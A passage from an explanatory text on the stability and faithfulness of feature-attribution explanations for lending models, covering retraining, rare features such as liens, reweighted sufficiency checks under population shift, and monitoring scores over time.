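The same experiments show that the faithfulness gap does not fully measure faithfulness. When Lim and colleagues only rotated GPT-2's dictionary, the gap closed from 7.63 to 0, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without rotating left a gap of 5.88 and still raised the score to 0.85. The theory bounds how much of the model's activity the dictionary's main directions miss, but it does not address whether the dictionary identifies the features that drive the output.

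### When the model is retrained

Retraining can change an explanation even if the population stays the same. When two features carry similar information, models of equal accuracy may rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no method can then rank every feature in a way that is both faithful to each model and the same for all of them. The proof is that if one model relies more on income and another relies more on debt, a faithful ranking must put income above debt for the first model and below it for the second.

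Caraker and colleagues also tested what happens when one outcome becomes rare. Their artificial data had ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group, giving 20 pairs of correlated features. They trained 30 models for each ratio of the two outcomes and recorded how often each pair changed places in the importance ranking. Seven of the 20 pairs were unstable when the outcomes were equally common, 19 were at a ratio of 1 to 3, and all 20 were from 1 to 5 onwards. They suggest that a small minority class provides less information, so more models that use the features differently can do almost equally well.

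The researchers changed the frequency of the outcome, and all the features were continuous measurements with no rare values, so this experiment does not show that rare features have unstable scores. Their rankings also describe each model as a whole rather than a single prediction. In another of their tests, correlated features with unequal effects never swapped ranks, even at a correlation of 0.95. A rare feature with a strong effect and no close substitute could therefore keep its rank.

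Their test on newsgroup posts comes closer to local explanations. They trained 50 models on TF-IDF features and found that the top-ranked word was unstable for 60% of documents, and the top three words were unstable for 91%. They did not compare rare words with common ones, so it is unclear whether word frequency contributed to the instability.

There is still a good statistical reason to expect trouble with rare features. In the earlier example of 10,000 past loans, the lien's weight had a standard error of 1.6 points. The table shows how often a newly trained linear model would rank the lien below a high card balance (which scores 1) for an applicant with both.

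| True effect of a lien | Ten liens in the training data | 100 liens in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3% | almost never |
| 2 points | 26% | 2% |

A feature that becomes more common can therefore get a more stable explanation, as long as the lender retrains on the new data. The score may change a lot the first time the lender retrains, because the old weight was based on so few cases. That change would correct the model, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong.

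Caraker and co-authors recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 models, which in their tests reduced the share of reversals to below 1%. Features that are close substitutes then get roughly equal scores. Averaging is a sensible way to learn which features predict an outcome in general. It is less suitable for explaining a decision to a refused applicant, because the lender used one model and the average may not describe it.

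### Checks before and after a change

If the lender knows roughly how the new population will differ, it can test its explanations before any new applications arrive. It gives each row in its test data a weight w, equal to the new frequency of that kind of row divided by the old one, and calculates

sufficiency = Σ w · [same prediction] / Σ w

over the rows to which the explanation applies. The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is the same and 0 if it is not. If liens are about to rise from 0.1% to 20%, rows with a lien get a weight of 200 and the others get 0.8. The sufficiency of "has a low card balance" then comes out at 0.80, as it should.

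The calculation depends heavily on the few rows with large weights. About 5,000 people in the lender's records have a low balance, and only about five of them also have a lien. After reweighting, the effective sample size is about 123 rows by the standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw². The result is also reliable only if people with liens in the new region resemble those five. If they tend to have other unusual features too, reweighting by liens alone will miss the effect of those features.

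Small samples limit direct checks in the same way. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the formula finds that the model refused all ten past applicants with a lien. At 95% confidence, the model could still accept up to 26% of such people. The auditor should repeat the test on applications from the new region once they arrive. Dasgupta and co-authors advise against deploying any explanation method without checking its faithfulness on the population it will be used on.

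After feature frequencies change, a lender can monitor the scores themselves. For example, if liens rise from 0.1% to 1% of applications and retraining lowers the lien's weight from 4 to 3, the lender can separate the effects of the new frequency and the new weight by scoring the old and new applications with both the old and new models. All scores in the table use the original reference sample.

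| Model | Applications | Mean absolute score of the lien | Score when a lien is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.008 | 3.996 |
| Old | New | 0.044 | 3.996 |
| New | Old | 0.006 | 2.997 |
| New | New | 0.033 | 2.997 |

Between the first and last rows, liens became more common and the model became more lenient toward people with liens, yet the lien's overall importance quadrupled. Someone who compared only those two rows might think the model had become harsher.

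This works only if the reference sample stays fixed. In a linear model, a feature's scores always average zero over the reference sample, so a lender that replaced the sample with each month's applications and tracked the average score would see no change, however common liens became. Comparisons across many rounds of retraining need even more caution. A simulation by Caraker and co-authors added a little noise to the data in each round. By round 31, the correlation between the first ranking of features and the current one had fallen to 0.18.

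Some changes in attribution scores are only noise. Reruns on the same model and data, like those in Patel's study, measure the noise from random sampling, but rare features add more because their counts vary by chance. In a month with 1,000 applications, a lender would expect one lien but could easily get none or three, which would put the lien's mean absolute score at 0.004 or 0.016. An alert based on that fourfold difference would be a false alarm, so the number of liens should appear next to the score.
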